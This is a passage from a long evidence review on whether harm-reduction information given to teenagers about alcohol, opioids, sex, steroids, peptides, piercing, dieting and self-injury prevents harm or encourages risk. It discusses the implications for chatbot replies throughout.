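Parents who buy a 15-year-old beer are facilitating drinking, whereas SHAHRP gave pupils only advice. The parental studies are therefore stronger evidence against a chatbot that helps plan a night of drinking than against one that explains when a drunk friend needs an ambulance. They may also be evidence against the second chatbot if part of the harm comes from teenagers taking a parent's gift of alcohol as approval. Researchers can't use these studies to separate the effect of that approval from the effect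 of the alcohol itself.

### Perceived risk

Teenagers who think a drug is dangerous are less likely to use it. Heward and colleagues report this pattern in several large data sets, and opponents of harm reduction cite it as a reason to expect risk compensation.

The pattern has at least three possible explanations. Fear may keep teenagers away from drugs, as those opponents assume. Teenagers who try a drug and come to no harm may decide that it isn't very dangerous, in which case the drug use came before the belief. Or teenagers whose friends use drugs may hear that drugs are safe and also have more chances to take them. Surveys that question teenagers only once can't distinguish between these explanations, and all three could be true.

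A direct test would measure whether harm reduction lowers perceived risk and whether use then rises. Heward and colleagues found few data even on whether it lowers perceived risk. The school trials offer some indirect evidence. In SHAHRP, pupils who took the lessons developed safer attitudes towards alcohol than the comparison group and drank less. The lessons focused on what can go wrong, so they may have worked partly by making alcohol seem more dangerous. In DEVS, attitudes ended up the same in both groups, but pupils who took the lessons drank less riskily. This suggests that practical skills can help even when attitudes don't change.

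Neither trial shows what happens when accurate information reassures teenagers, such as by correcting an exaggerated fear. Perceived risk is linked to use, so reassuring replies are worth testing, but that link is a weak reason to withhold warnings.

### Overdose deaths and naloxone

Illegal drug use among American teenagers has fallen. *Statement of Deepa Camenga* (2025), testimony to Congress on behalf of the American Academy of Pediatrics, gives figures from a national survey of school pupils. In 2024, 12% of 12th-graders had ever used an illegal drug other than cannabis, down from 31% in 2001. Among 8th-graders, who are mostly 13 or 14, the share fell from 17% to 8%. Past-year misuse of opioid painkillers among 12th-graders also fell, from 9.2% in 2009 to less than 1% in 2024.

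The rate of fatal overdoses among 10- to 19-year-olds, however, rose by 109% between 2019 and 2021. Camenga attributes much of the rise to fentanyl in the drug supply, including in counterfeit pills that look like ordinary medicines. There was evidence of such pills in nearly a quarter of the deaths. In MacCoun's formula, the average harm per use had risen by far more than the number of users had fallen.

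Overdose deaths in the United States have fallen for the first time since 2018, though not in every state or group, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025). The data cover people of all ages. Opioid addiction remains a sizeable problem among teenagers. Camenga cites a government estimate that 317,000 Americans aged 12 to 17, about one in 100, had an opioid use disorder in 2023.

Bystanders can safely give naloxone to someone who has overdosed, even without medical training. States have passed laws that make naloxone easier to get, and *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* reports that these laws were followed by 9% to 14% fewer overdose deaths in the general population. Critics worry that teenagers will take more risks if they know an antidote is available.

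Bruzelius and colleagues (2023), in *Naloxone expansion is not associated with increases in adolescent heroin use*, studied adolescent drug use in 44 states between 2007 and 2019. They compared changes in states that had expanded naloxone access with changes in other states over the same years. Passing a naloxone law was not associated with any change in the share of adolescents who had ever used heroin or injected drugs. Higher pharmacy dispensing of naloxone was associated with slightly lower odds of heroin use (an odds ratio of 0.95, where 1 means no difference) and slightly higher odds of injecting (1.07). Both differences are small enough that something else about the states could explain them.

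The study is good evidence against a large rise in teenage heroin use, but it is less able to detect a small one because so few teenagers use heroin. Heward and colleagues give figures of 0.2% to 0.3% for the school years surveyed in 2022. Many teenagers may also not have known that their state had changed its naloxone law. Teenagers told about naloxone by a chatbot would know about it, so the study doesn't show how they would respond. However, *Addressing adolescent substance use with a public health prevention framework* reports that adolescents generally know little about overdose risk, so many of them would have something useful to learn.

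### Needle exchanges and the lack of data on under-18s

Needle exchanges are more visible to teenagers than naloxone laws. Heward and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Marx, Brahmbhatt and colleagues asked 14- to 16-year-olds how they reacted to seeing people who use drugs at an exchange. Of those asked, 46% said it deterred them, 11.1% said it encouraged them, and 42.4% said it made no difference.

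On balance, the sight put teenagers off, perhaps because it showed them what addiction can look like. The 11.1% still matters, because a small group that starts injecting could suffer more harm than is prevented by putting off a larger group that would never have tried drugs anyway. But the teenagers were predicting their own reactions, and the study didn't track whether any of them went on to use drugs.

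Heward and colleagues also cite a study of people aged 13 to 23 who already injected drugs. Most did not believe that needle exchanges led people to start injecting earlier, inject more often or put off treatment. Their experience makes their views worth considering, but they had an interest in keeping the exchanges open, and some were adults.

Heward and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how well harm reduction works for adolescents who use opioids, but they argue that the adult evidence on naloxone and sterile syringes applies at any age. Their argument is convincing for the physical effects of these supplies but less so for behaviour, since teenagers tend to be more impulsive than adults and more influenced by their friends. Most studies that follow under-18s closely are about alcohol, and lessons that get teenagers to drink less may not work for pills that could contain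 fentanyl.

Better evidence will be hard to collect while so few teenagers receive these services. *Addiction medicine consultation and harm reduction among adolescents* (Ali, Shell et al., 2025) reviewed 315 emergency department visits between 2019 and 2021 by patients aged 19 or younger who had a substance use disorder. Staff provided counselling or education at 39% of the visits related to substance use, provided harm reduction at 8.5% and prescribed naloxone at 3.4%.

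## Does information about contraception and safer sex protect teenagers?

Researchers have studied sex education for under-18s far more thoroughly than needle exchange or naloxone. Lessons that told American teenagers to wait until marriage had almost no effect on whether they had sex. Comprehensive sex education teaches contraception and safer sex, and often recommends waiting as well. It usually doesn't lead to more sex, but its benefits are smaller and less reliable than its supporters tend to suggest. When schools handed out condoms without requiring counselling, births to teenagers rose.

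### Lessons about waiting until marriage

The 1996 federal law on abstinence education required the programmes it funded to teach that sex outside marriage was likely to do psychological and physical harm. Mark and Wu (2022), in *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, add that teachers could mention contraception only to emphasise how often it fails.

Congress then authorised a randomised evaluation, which Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues completed in 2007. *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, a summary from the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers programmes in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi that each provided more than 50 hours of lessons. Researchers randomly chose which children to offer a programme, then surveyed 2,057 children from both groups four to six years later, when their average age was about 16 and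 a half.

| | Offered the lessons | Not offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Had no sex in the past year | 56% | 55% |
| Had sex and always used a condom | 23% | 23% |
| Had sex and sometimes used a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Had sex and never used a condom | 4% | 4% |
| Believed condoms never prevent HIV | 21% | 17% |
| Believed condoms never prevent herpes or HPV | 23% | 15% |

The lessons didn't delay sex. Among teenagers who had had sex, the average age at first sex was 14.9, both for those offered the lessons and for those who weren't. The lessons also didn't lead to more unprotected sex, as critics had feared they would. They left more teenagers falsely believing that condoms are useless against infections, but they also taught some correct facts. For example, 73% of those offered the lessons knew that birth control pills never prevent HIV, compared with 69% of the others.

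Both groups could also learn about sex elsewhere. Schools in Miami and Milwaukee taught the subject to everyone, so the study there compared ordinary sex education with and without extra abstinence lessons. Some children were in third grade when they joined, and a message about sex may not last from age eight to sixteen.

Some abstinence programmes ask teenagers to sign a virginity pledge, a promise not to have sex until marriage. Earlier studies found that pledgers started having sex later than other teenagers, but pledgers were far more religious to begin with. In *Patient Teenagers?* (2009), Rosenbaum therefore matched 289 pledgers with 645 non-pledgers who had been similar a year before the pledge on 128 measures, including religious belief and attitudes to sex and birth control.

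Five years after the pledge, 73% of pledgers and 76% of matched non-pledgers had had sex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 82% of pledgers denied ever having pledged. Among unmarried people who had had sex, 24% of pledgers and 34% of non-pledgers had always used a condom in the past year, while 28% of pledgers and 20% of non-pledgers had never used one.

In terms of the earlier formula, about as many people had sex, but they took fewer precautions, which should raise the harm per act. However, urine tests found no clear difference in sexually transmitted infections, and the two groups were about equally likely to have used a condom the last time they had sex.

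Rosenbaum suggests that abstinence programmes may make people doubt condoms, and cites a 2004 congressional review that found incorrect information in 11 of 13 federally funded programmes. The randomised evaluation partly supports this explanation, since the lessons did increase doubt, but the teenagers who were offered them used condoms as often as the comparison group. Random assignment makes that result more trustworthy than a comparison of people who chose to pledge with people who did not. The doubts may affect behaviour only later, since the pledgers were about 22 at the last survey. Either way, a chatbot that exaggerated how often condoms fail could harm teenagers who go on to have sex, and there is little evidence that it would persuade others to wait.

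### An abstinence course that delayed first sex

One randomised trial of abstinence education had a much better result. Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong (2010) recruited 662 pupils aged 10 to 15 from four middle schools serving low-income African American communities. The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to five courses, according to *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors*, an account from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial. Four lasted eight hours over two weekend sessions, and the fifth was a 12-hour version of the comprehensive course.

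*Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* gives the number of pupils in each eight-hour course who were still abstinent two years later. The table shows the share who had started having sex, calculated from these numbers.

| Course | Started having sex within two years |
|---|---|
| Abstinence | 31 of 95 (33%) |
| Comprehensive (abstinence and condoms) | 40 of 97 (41%) |
| General health, with no sex education | 41 of 88 (47%) |
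| Safer sex, with no advice to abstain | 44 of 85 (52%) |

NIMH reports a slightly larger gap between the abstinence and general health groups, 33% against 49%. Only the abstinence group's results differed from the general health group's by more than chance could readily explain. The difference between the abstinence and comprehensive groups could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the abstinence course worked because it left out condoms.

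The course differed from the federally funded programmes in several ways. It focused on helping pupils avoid pregnancy and infection, reach their own goals and resist pressure, and it didn't tell them to wait for marriage. The researchers told the teachers not to disparage condoms and to correct pupils who underestimated how well condoms prevent infection. Loretta Jemmott, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2010) that the course "did not bash sex". The team had designed it after long discussions with young people about which messages might persuade them.

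This may explain why the course delayed sex without the drawback that Rosenbaum found among pledgers. Pupils who had sex after taking it were about as likely to use condoms as those who had sex after the comprehensive course (25 of 33 versus 29 of 37). A teacher can therefore encourage 12-year-olds to wait without misleading them about protection.

The comprehensive courses instead lowered the share of pupils who reported multiple partners, which was about 9%, compared with 14% in the general health group. None of the courses significantly increased consistent condom use, not even the safer sex course, in which pupils practised using condoms and negotiating their use.

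The most relevant comparison for a chatbot is between the safer sex course, which resembles a reply with safety information alone, and the comprehensive course, which resembles one that also advises against the activity. Fewer pupils started having sex after the comprehensive course, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. Adding advice to wait didn't backfire, and at this age it may well have helped.

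According to the trial report, the result should not be applied to all adolescents. Three-quarters of the pupils hadn't had sex when the trial began, and advice to wait is more realistic for a 12-year-old than for a 17-year-old in a relationship. The evidence also comes from pupils' own reports, and the researchers could determine whether pupils had started having sex for only about 90 in each group.

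A later trial by Jemmott's team supports only part of the earlier result. *Effect of Parent‐Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication*, a review of programmes that involve parents, describes two 12-hour abstinence courses, one religious and one secular, that the team taught to parents and adolescents together. One course reduced the number of recent sexual partners, but neither changed consistent condom use.

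### How well does comprehensive sex education work?

Chin and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of group programmes for 10- to 19-year-olds for the Community Guide, a US series of evidence reviews. They found that comprehensive programmes reduced risky sexual behaviour, and the expert panel behind the guide recommended them. The panel considered the evidence on abstinence education too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

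More of the pooled evidence concerned what teenagers said they did than whether they caught an infection. *A synthesis of meta-analytic evidence of behavioral interventions to reduce HIV/STIs* reports that Chin's analysis had 48 results for condom use and 29 for unprotected sex, but only eight for sexually transmitted infections. Neither a programme's length nor whether it took place in a school made a significant difference to its results. These findings are mildly encouraging for brief advice, though all the programmes involved group meetings.

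Critics of comprehensive education worry about mixed messages. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* (Underhill, Operario and Montgomery, 2007) describes the objection that advice about condoms may undermine advice to abstain, or the reverse. The same objection applies to a chatbot that tells a teenager to wait and then explains contraception.

Most of the evidence suggests that sex education doesn't increase risky sexual behaviour. *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* pooled studies of mostly comprehensive programmes and found that pupils started having sex later, used condoms more and had fewer partners. None of the studies found an increase in risky behaviour. Very few of them tested abstinence-only lessons, so the analysis can't show which approach is better.

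Other reviewers are much less positive. According to *Development of Contextually-relevant Sexuality Education*, Weed and Ericksen analysed 60 studies of comprehensive education in schools and found that it didn't increase abstinence or condom use a year after the programmes ended. They also found no reduction in pregnancies or infections. Several studies found harmful effects, such as more pupils starting to have sex, while some abstinence programmes had lasting benefits. Requiring effects to last a year is a demanding test but a reasonable one, since a 14-year-old may not need the advice until 16.

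The US government's Teen Pregnancy Prevention programme provided a large test of comprehensive sex education. It began in 2010, spent more than $100 million a year and had reached about 980,000 teenagers by 2016. Most of the money went to courses that had already succeeded in at least one rigorous study, but many failed when other organisations tried them. Mark and Wu describe a review of 19 such attempts, in which about a fifth succeeded again and 42% didn't. The rest were inconclusive because of flaws in how they were carried out.

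New courses did slightly better. Of the 22 in the same review, eight led to moderate falls in pregnancy and unprotected sex, eight had no effect and six had compromised evaluations. A meta-analysis that combined new and repeated courses found only small effects on whether teenagers had sex or used contraception, and these could have been due to chance. One popular course, the Teen Outreach Program, succeeded in 1997 but had no effect when organisations later taught it on a large scale.

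These results suggest that the first successes were partly luck, or depended on unusually committed staff. One good trial is therefore a weak basis for a policy, and that includes the trial of Jemmott's abstinence course. A company that found one version of a chatbot's advice helpful would need to test it again after changing the wording, the model or the age of the users.

Mark and Wu looked for effects that the trials could have missed. Trials in the federal programme typically followed teenagers for 9 to 24 months, and none measured births. About a third included only middle school pupils, few of whom would have become pregnant in that time whatever they learned. Mark and Wu instead used birth certificates from 2,927 US counties, 55 of which received the federal money. They compared how teenage birth rates changed in funded and unfunded counties in the same state.

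Mark and Wu's preferred estimate is that funding reduced births to 14- to 19-year-olds by 3.3%, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 6.3%. In a county with 30 births a year for every 1,000 teenage girls, that means about one fewer birth per 1,000 girls each year. This was the most cautious of their estimates, and other methods gave reductions of up to 8.6%. Birth rates in the two sets of counties moved in parallel before the funding began, which makes it more likely that the funding caused the difference.

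The estimated reduction grew from about 1.5% in the first year to 7.0% in the fifth. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect, but the pattern could explain why short trials found so little effect. Younger pupils may have used what they learned only when they became sexually active.

The county-wide average probably understates the effect on teenagers who took part, because most teenagers in a funded county didn't. But the study can't show how much of the reduction came from information. The Teen Outreach Program included community service and support from adults, and some courses took place in clinics, where teenagers could presumably get contraceptives too. A few courses taught little or nothing about preventing pregnancy. The result is better evidence for funding a mixture of lessons, adult support and clinic work than for giving teenagers facts about contraception.

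### HPV vaccination and free condoms

Vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, offers a test of risk compensation. Some parents feared that girls would take the vaccine as permission to have sex, or think it protected against more diseases than it does. Jena and colleagues (2015) used US insurance records to compare rates of sexually transmitted infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated girls, before and after the vaccinated girls had their first dose. Comparing the change over time matters because girls who get vaccinated may already differ from those who don't. They found no sign that vaccination led to more infections.

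*No difference in sexual behavior of adolescent girls following Human Papilloma Virus vaccination*, a questionnaire study of 12- to 15-year-olds in two Ugandan districts, reached a similar conclusion but is much weaker evidence. The unvaccinated girls were mostly older, and older girls are more likely to have had sex, so the age gap could have hidden an increase in sexual activity among the vaccinated girls. Some girls may also have been afraid to answer honestly at school.

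HPV vaccination is a favourable case for harm reduction because it works whatever a girl does afterwards and gives her little reason to change her sexual behaviour. Condoms, by contrast, depend on people having them, deciding to use them and using them correctly each time.

Buckles and Hungerman (2018), in *The Incidental Fertility Effects of School Condom Distribution Programs*, compared US counties and years with different levels of access to condoms at school. They found that access increased teenage births by about 12%. The increase came from communities where schools handed out condoms without mandatory counselling. Where counselling was mandatory, births stayed the same or fell, although those estimates varied more with the method of analysis.

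Births may have risen because teenagers had more sex, but the increase in sex would have had to be large. If free condoms had cut the average risk of a birth by 20% each time teenagers had sex, teenagers would have needed to have sex 40% more often for births to rise by 12%. Another possibility is that some couples switched to condoms from a more reliable method, such as the pill, or used condoms incorrectly. That would have raised the risk each time, so births could have increased without much more sex. Birth figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

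Counselling could help in either case. A counsellor can explain how to use a condom, mention that the pill or an implant prevents pregnancy more reliably, and recommend using condoms as well to prevent infection. They can also advise waiting to have sex. If this advice is why births didn't rise in places with counselling, a chatbot's answer should provide some of the same benefit. A reply that only tells a 16-year-old where to find free condoms resembles the programmes that were followed by more births, whereas one that compares methods and explains what to do if a condom breaks is closer to counselling.

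Compulsory counselling may have put pupils off collecting condoms, in which case births would have stayed the same because the programme had changed very little. The schools that required it may also have differed in other ways, such as having more staff or better health lessons. A counsellor can also ask questions, notice that a pupil is frightened and arrange an appointment, whereas a pupil may skim a written reply for the address. The exception is a good reason to test chatbot replies that include counselling, but it doesn't show that they would work.

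The result is also a reason not to judge advice by whether it makes one method more popular. A chatbot could persuade many teenagers to use condoms and still increase pregnancies if enough of them gave up a more effective method. Evaluators would need to ask what contraception teenagers were using before they read the reply.

### Information without access to contraception

Mark and Wu report that trials of pregnancy prevention programmes consistently improved teenagers' knowledge of contraception and attitudes towards it, even when behaviour hardly changed. As in the alcohol trials, the comparison groups could still learn from ordinary lessons, friends, websites and pornography.

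A Ugandan trial is closer to a teenager reading a chatbot's reply, because participants took the lessons on a computer. *Adolescent Abstinence and Unprotected Sex in CyberSenga, an Internet-Based HIV Prevention Program* reports on 366 adolescents, half of whom received the online programme. Six months later, 75% of each group had abstained from sex in the previous three months.

The average may hide different effects on different teenagers. Among those who were sexually active at the start, 68% of the online group had recently abstained, compared with 55% of the control group. Among those who had been abstinent, the online group did slightly worse, at 78% compared with 81%. This pattern fits the earlier example of determined and curious askers. But only 83 participants were sexually active at the start, and both differences could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives a reason to report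 the two groups separately, but it doesn't establish that the effects differ.

Better access to contraception seems to reduce teenage births more than education does. Mark and Wu compare their 3.3% reduction with the effect of a Colorado programme that began in 2009 and made contraceptives easier to get through clinics. Its estimated effect was about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the two programmes served different places and reached different shares of teenagers. Colorado's clinics also gave advice with the contraceptives, and the condom study suggests that access without advice can go wrong.

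The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2025 guidance on contraception combines the two by asking paediatricians to counsel adolescents about their options and help them get the method they choose, through a prescription or a referral. A chatbot can explain the methods, but it can't examine a patient, check for a medical reason to avoid a particular method or fit an implant. It can help a teenager get contraception only by explaining which kinds of clinic or pharmacy provide each method, roughly what happens at an appointment and what to ask.

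Practical details of this kind may matter more than another explanation of how contraception works. A teenager who already knows that the pill prevents pregnancy may not know how to get it, or may avoid a clinic for fear that it will tell their parents. Information can teach them how to get the pill, but it can remove that fear only if the clinic's rules protect their privacy.

Emergency contraception is the clearest case in which a fact can help at once. Suppose a 17-year-old tells a chatbot that a condom broke last night. Emergency contraception has to be used within a few days, and the pills generally work better the sooner someone takes them. American pharmacies sell one type without a prescription to customers of any age. A teenager who learns this can act on it the same day, while a bare refusal could delay them. None of these sex education trials tested advice given at such a moment,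 so their modest average effects are weak evidence of how useful it would be. As with a drug someone has already taken, the answer can't encourage what has already happened, but knowing about the pills could make sex seem less risky next time.

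## Does harm reduction extend to steroids, dieting, body piercing and self-injury?

Harm reduction is easier to apply when it prevents something the teenager doesn't want, such as pregnancy, in the case of condoms and emergency contraception, or infection, in the case of sterile piercing needles. It is harder when the danger comes from the effect the teenager wants, such as muscle growth from steroids or weight loss from starvation, and hardest when the teenager intends the injury. Researchers have also studied these activities far less than drinking or sex, and in most of their trials they tried to prevent the activity, not make it safer.

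### Steroids

Anabolic steroids are versions of testosterone that build muscle. They can stunt a teenager's growth, damage the liver, raise the risk of a heart attack and cause severe mood disorders. Sharing needles to inject them can spread HIV and hepatitis. *Effects of a Multidimensional Anabolic Steroid Prevention Intervention* (Goldberg, Elliot and colleagues, 1996) reports that steroid use among high school football players in Portland, Oregon, rose from 1.1% in 1987 to 5.7% in 1991.

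Goldberg, Bents and colleagues (1991), in *Anabolic steroid education and adolescents*, gave football players one of two lectures with handouts, one covering only the risks of steroids and the other covering both risks and benefits. Players who heard the balanced lecture became more likely to agree that steroids cause five of the ten adverse effects the researchers asked about. Those who heard only about risks didn't change their minds about any of them. *Efficient Ways to Combat Doping in a Sports Education Context!?*, a 2021 review, lists the risk-only lecture as a 20-minute talk in a study of 191 boys, which is no longer than a long conversation with a chatbot.

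The players presumably knew that steroids build muscle, and a speaker who left that out may have lost their trust. But the experiment measured beliefs, not drug use. Goldberg, MacKinnon and colleagues (2000) report in *The Adolescents Training and Learning to Avoid Steroids Program* that an earlier knowledge-only course changed neither intentions nor use, while the risks-only approach made players more interested in steroids. A chatbot therefore has some reason to admit that steroids work when it explains what else they do, though there is no evidence that the admission alone would keep anyone from taking them.

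The programme in the 2000 paper, known as ATLAS, taught players about nutrition and strength training as alternatives to steroids. Players also practised refusing drugs and searched bodybuilding magazines for advertisements for treatments of steroid side effects, such as acne and breast growth. Teammates led about 60% of the classroom work. The researchers randomly assigned 31 schools either to the programme or to a comparison group that received a pamphlet warning about the risks.

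Over three years, 3,207 players joined the study. By the end of the football season, seven players in the ATLAS schools had started using steroids, compared with 18 in the pamphlet schools. After a year, the figures for the first two groups of players were nine in the ATLAS schools and 19 in the pamphlet schools. The pamphlet schools had slightly more players, but not enough to explain the gap.

These numbers are small, and the researchers used a lenient statistical test that looked only for a difference in the expected direction. Even on that test, the one-year difference could have been due to chance. So could the end-of-season difference when the researchers compared whole schools, which is the fairer comparison because they had randomised schools, not individual players. The players knew that research staff could identify their answers, so some users may not have reported their use.

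The evidence that ATLAS changed players' beliefs is firmer. They became more convinced that steroids are harmful and that they could suffer the effects themselves, and both changes lasted a year. Halliburton and Fritz (2017), in *Health beliefs as a key determinant of intent to use anabolic-androgenic steroids*, reanalysed data on 1,068 players and found that these beliefs helped to explain the programme's results, as did scepticism about advertisements and the ability to turn down offers. Risk compensation therefore wasn't a concern.

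A sister programme for girls, ATHENA, had more mixed results. *Preventing substance use and disordered eating* (Elliot, Goldberg and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial with 928 athletes from 18 schools, with an average age of 15.4. After eight 45-minute sessions, girls in the programme used fewer diet pills than the comparison group, and fewer of them had started using steroids, amphetamines or sports supplements, which the trial counted as one category. CrimeSolutions' *Athletes Targeting Healthy Exercise & Nutrition Alternatives*, a US government rating of the programme, reports no significant effect on performance-enhancing substances in the same trial. The two accounts may use different measures, but neither gives a separate result for steroids. A later survey of participants who had left school found that the difference in diet pill use had disappeared, though only about half replied.

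CrimeSolutions describes ATHENA as harm reduction, although its lessons mainly taught girls to avoid these drugs. None of these trials tested advice for teenagers who already take steroids. Telling them never to share needles and to treat chest pain as an emergency could prevent some harm, but a clean needle doesn't protect a 15-year-old's growth or heart from the drug itself. *Non-medical use of exogenous testosterone and anabolic–androgenic substances in young men*, a review from March 2026, concludes that no non-medical use of steroids can be considered safe. A plan for how much to take and when would mostly help the drug work, so it is facilitation even if it includes health checks.

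A chatbot can also encourage a user to see a doctor. *Prevalence and Correlates of Anabolic–Androgenic Steroid Use in Australian Adolescents* notes that steroid users are reluctant to tell health professionals about the drugs or their side effects. It also found a link between steroid use and symptoms of eating disorders, so a teenager who asks about steroids may have those symptoms too.

### Peptides and other unapproved drugs

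American teenagers report far less steroid use than they did two decades ago, according to the University of Michigan's *Steroid use falls, but creatine use climbs rapidly*. They also see steroids as less harmful than they used to, and many more now take creatine, a legal muscle-building supplement. The university links these trends to "looksmaxxing", an online subculture of mostly boys and young men who try to maximise their attractiveness.

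Some teenagers have become interested in injectable peptides. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and a few, such as insulin, are well-tested medicines, but the ones now causing concern are not. The University of Queensland's *Popularity of injectable peptides surges online and regulation isn't keeping up* (2026) describes synthetic peptides moving from laboratories to social media, where sellers promote them for muscle growth, recovery from injury and sharper thinking. The Medical Republic's *Peptide craze sparks Lancet warning* reports that TikTok videos tagged "peptides" had more than 230 million views by April 2026. A doctor quoted in the AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about injectable peptides* sees growing interest among high school and college students. Neither the view count nor the doctor's impression shows how many teenagers inject peptides, and that number may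 still be small.

There is hardly any data from human trials of these products, according to *Peptides*, an article for British doctors (Wilkinson, 2026). Partnership to End Addiction's *Peptides and Teens* finds very little research on whether they are safe or effective for teenagers. Some peptides act on the body's growth hormone system, which worries doctors because teenagers are still developing. *Social media, peptides, and performance enhancement*, from the Californian children's hospital CHOC, adds that unapproved health products have sometimes contained substances not listed on the label.

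This ignorance limits harm reduction, because safety advice depends on knowing the dangers. Doctors can explain why taking ecstasy and cocaine together strains the heart, but nobody has tested advice for a 16-year-old who wants to use an untested peptide. A chatbot that offered advice anyway would be repeating sellers' claims and forum anecdotes, and its confident tone could make the product seem better understood than it is. More teenagers might then inject it, with little or no reduction in the risk to each of them.

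The lack of evidence is worth explaining, though, because teenagers who have seen only enthusiastic videos may not realise that no one has studied the long-term effects or that the vial may contain something else. They can also learn that shared needles spread infection and that trouble breathing after an injection is an emergency, and none of this requires knowing how the peptide works.

Doctors can give more specific warnings about selective androgen receptor modulators (SARMs), which act on some of the same tissues as steroids. *Self-Reported Side Effects Associated With Selective Androgen Receptor Modulators* reports that US regulators have approved none of them, that sellers target young people on social media, and that the drugs are associated with sudden liver damage and long-term suppression of testosterone. Knowing this gives a boy reason to avoid SARMs, or to see a doctor quickly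 if he has taken them and his skin or eyes turn yellow.

### Piercing and tattooing

*Adolescent and Young Adult Tattooing, Piercing, and Scarification* (Breuner and Levine, 2017) is the American Academy of Pediatrics' first clinical report on body modification. It explains to paediatricians how to anticipate and prevent medical complications, which are uncommon. ECRI's summary of the report, *Tattooing, Piercing, and Scarification Have Gone Mainstream* (2017), notes that the complication rate for tattoos is unknown but that complaints are rare given how many people have tattoos. In 2010, 38% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had at least one.

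Most of the physical danger of a piercing or tattoo comes from how it is done and how the wearer looks after it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the academy's report warns that most piercing guns are not sterilised. A teenager who learns this can choose a studio that uses sterile, single-use needles and still get the earring. The Hospitalist cites a study of 1,598 first-year Italian university students in which 60% knew that tattooing and piercing can transmit HIV, but only 34% knew this about hepatitis B and 38% about hepatitis C. Teenagers who learn about the hepatitis B risk can protect themselves by getting vaccinated.

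The case for safety information is strongest for body piercing. Hygiene advice doesn't interfere with what the teenager wants, so they have little reason to ignore it. A list of possible infections is also unlikely to tempt someone who had no interest in a piercing. The argument rests on how infections spread and on clinical experience, not on a trial that compared informed and uninformed teenagers. However, it needs fewer assumptions about behaviour than the argument for steroid advice.

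Teenagers can regret a body modification even if it was done hygienically. A tattoo is hard to remove, and in Britain it is illegal to tattoo anyone under 18. In *Effects of body modification are more than just skin deep*, Breuner told Contemporary Pediatrics that she hoped informed young people would make decisions they didn't regret. Informing them means discussing permanence as well as infection. Instructions for piercing a friend at home would be facilitation, but a teenager whose home piercing is red, hot and increasingly painful needs to know that it may be infected, no matter who did it.

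A question about piercing is also weak evidence that something is wrong. NEJM Journal Watch reports that body modification no longer occurs mainly among high-risk young people and should not be confused by doctors with self-injury. But Breuner and Levine say body modification may occur alongside risky behaviour, so a clinician may still want to ask about the rest of the teenager's life.

### Extreme dieting

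Someone with anorexia, an eating disorder, restricts food to the point of illness and usually fears gaining weight. Diet tips differ from piercing hygiene because the weight loss the teenager wants is itself the danger, so advice that helps achieve it usually makes the illness worse. For example, a trick for coping with hunger may make an afternoon more bearable but also allow the diet to continue for another month.

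Even warnings can backfire. If a chatbot states the weight or food intake at which the body begins to fail, a teenager with an eating disorder may treat the number as a target or as proof that they are not yet ill enough to need help. A list of signs that parents notice could teach them what to hide. In terms of the earlier formula, such replies might make each day of disordered eating less harmful but add many more of those days.

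Teaching teenagers about food in general doesn't seem to have this effect. *Growth and Maturation Assessment in Youth Sport*, from August 2026, reviews programmes for female athletes, including ATHENA, and concludes that structured education about nutrition, development and body image can reduce the risk of eating disorders. Girls in ATHENA became less likely to say they would use diet pills in future. These lessons taught athletes to eat enough for their sport and to question images of thin women, which is very different from advising them how to fast.

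Supervised weight treatment is closer to dieting advice, and it too seems safer than one might fear. In a 2019 systematic review of obesity treatment that included dietary changes, Hiba Jebeile and colleagues found that symptoms of eating disorders, such as binge eating, tended to fall in children and adolescents after professionally run treatment. The review mostly compared the same young people before and after treatment, so some might have improved anyway, and an average can hide a few who got worse. It covered young people with overweight or obesity, so its results don't apply to an underweight teenager who wants to lose more weight.

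A chatbot's diet advice can read the same as a dietitian's, but a dietitian weighs the patient, checks whether losing weight is appropriate, and sees them again, so the plan can change if eating becomes an obsession. A chatbot has only the teenager's own account, and a person with anorexia may sincerely believe something false about their condition. The chatbot can safely say that fainting, chest pain or an irregular heartbeat needs urgent medical care, and that a doctor can help even if the teenager doesn't look thin. Calorie limits, target weights and ways to suppress hunger should be left to a professional who can see the patient.

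### Self-injury

Self-injury means deliberately hurting one's own body, often to cope with overwhelming distress and without wanting to die. In 2017 the Journal of Medical Ethics published a dispute over whether clinicians should ever temporarily accept it. Sullivan (2017) argued in *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?* that clinicians sometimes have a duty to let a patient continue self-injuring as part of an agreed treatment programme, because this leads to less harm overall than trying to stop them.

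In his summary of the argument, *Harm* (2017), Sullivan supports harm minimisation because many people who injure themselves say it helps, attempts to stop them often fail, and coercion overrides the choices of patients who are capable of making them. He doesn't recommend it as routine practice. He accepts that clinicians may need to override a patient's wishes, for example to prevent suicide in psychotic depression, and he wants harm minimisation only alongside psychological therapy that helps the patient change.

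Pickard and Pearce (2017), in *Balancing costs and benefits*, accept some harm minimisation for people who self-injure and live in the community, such as encouraging reflection and teaching them to care for their wounds. They reject supplying hospital patients with the means to injure themselves. A patient may take the staff's cooperation as confirmation that they are worthless and deserve to be hurt. Other patients may copy the behaviour, as happened at specialist units that tried harm minimisation, including one where Pearce worked in the 1990s. Staff can also misjudge the danger, because a distressed patient's state of mind can change quickly.

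This objection to safety information matters most for chatbots. People who use drugs mostly don't want the damage, so they have good reason to use a warning as intended. People who injure themselves intend some damage, and could use the medical facts in a warning to cause a worse injury. The objection doesn't apply equally to all of them, since many want relief from distress and don't want a more serious wound. But a chatbot can't reliably tell who wants to cause a worse injury, and a person's intentions may change within an evening.

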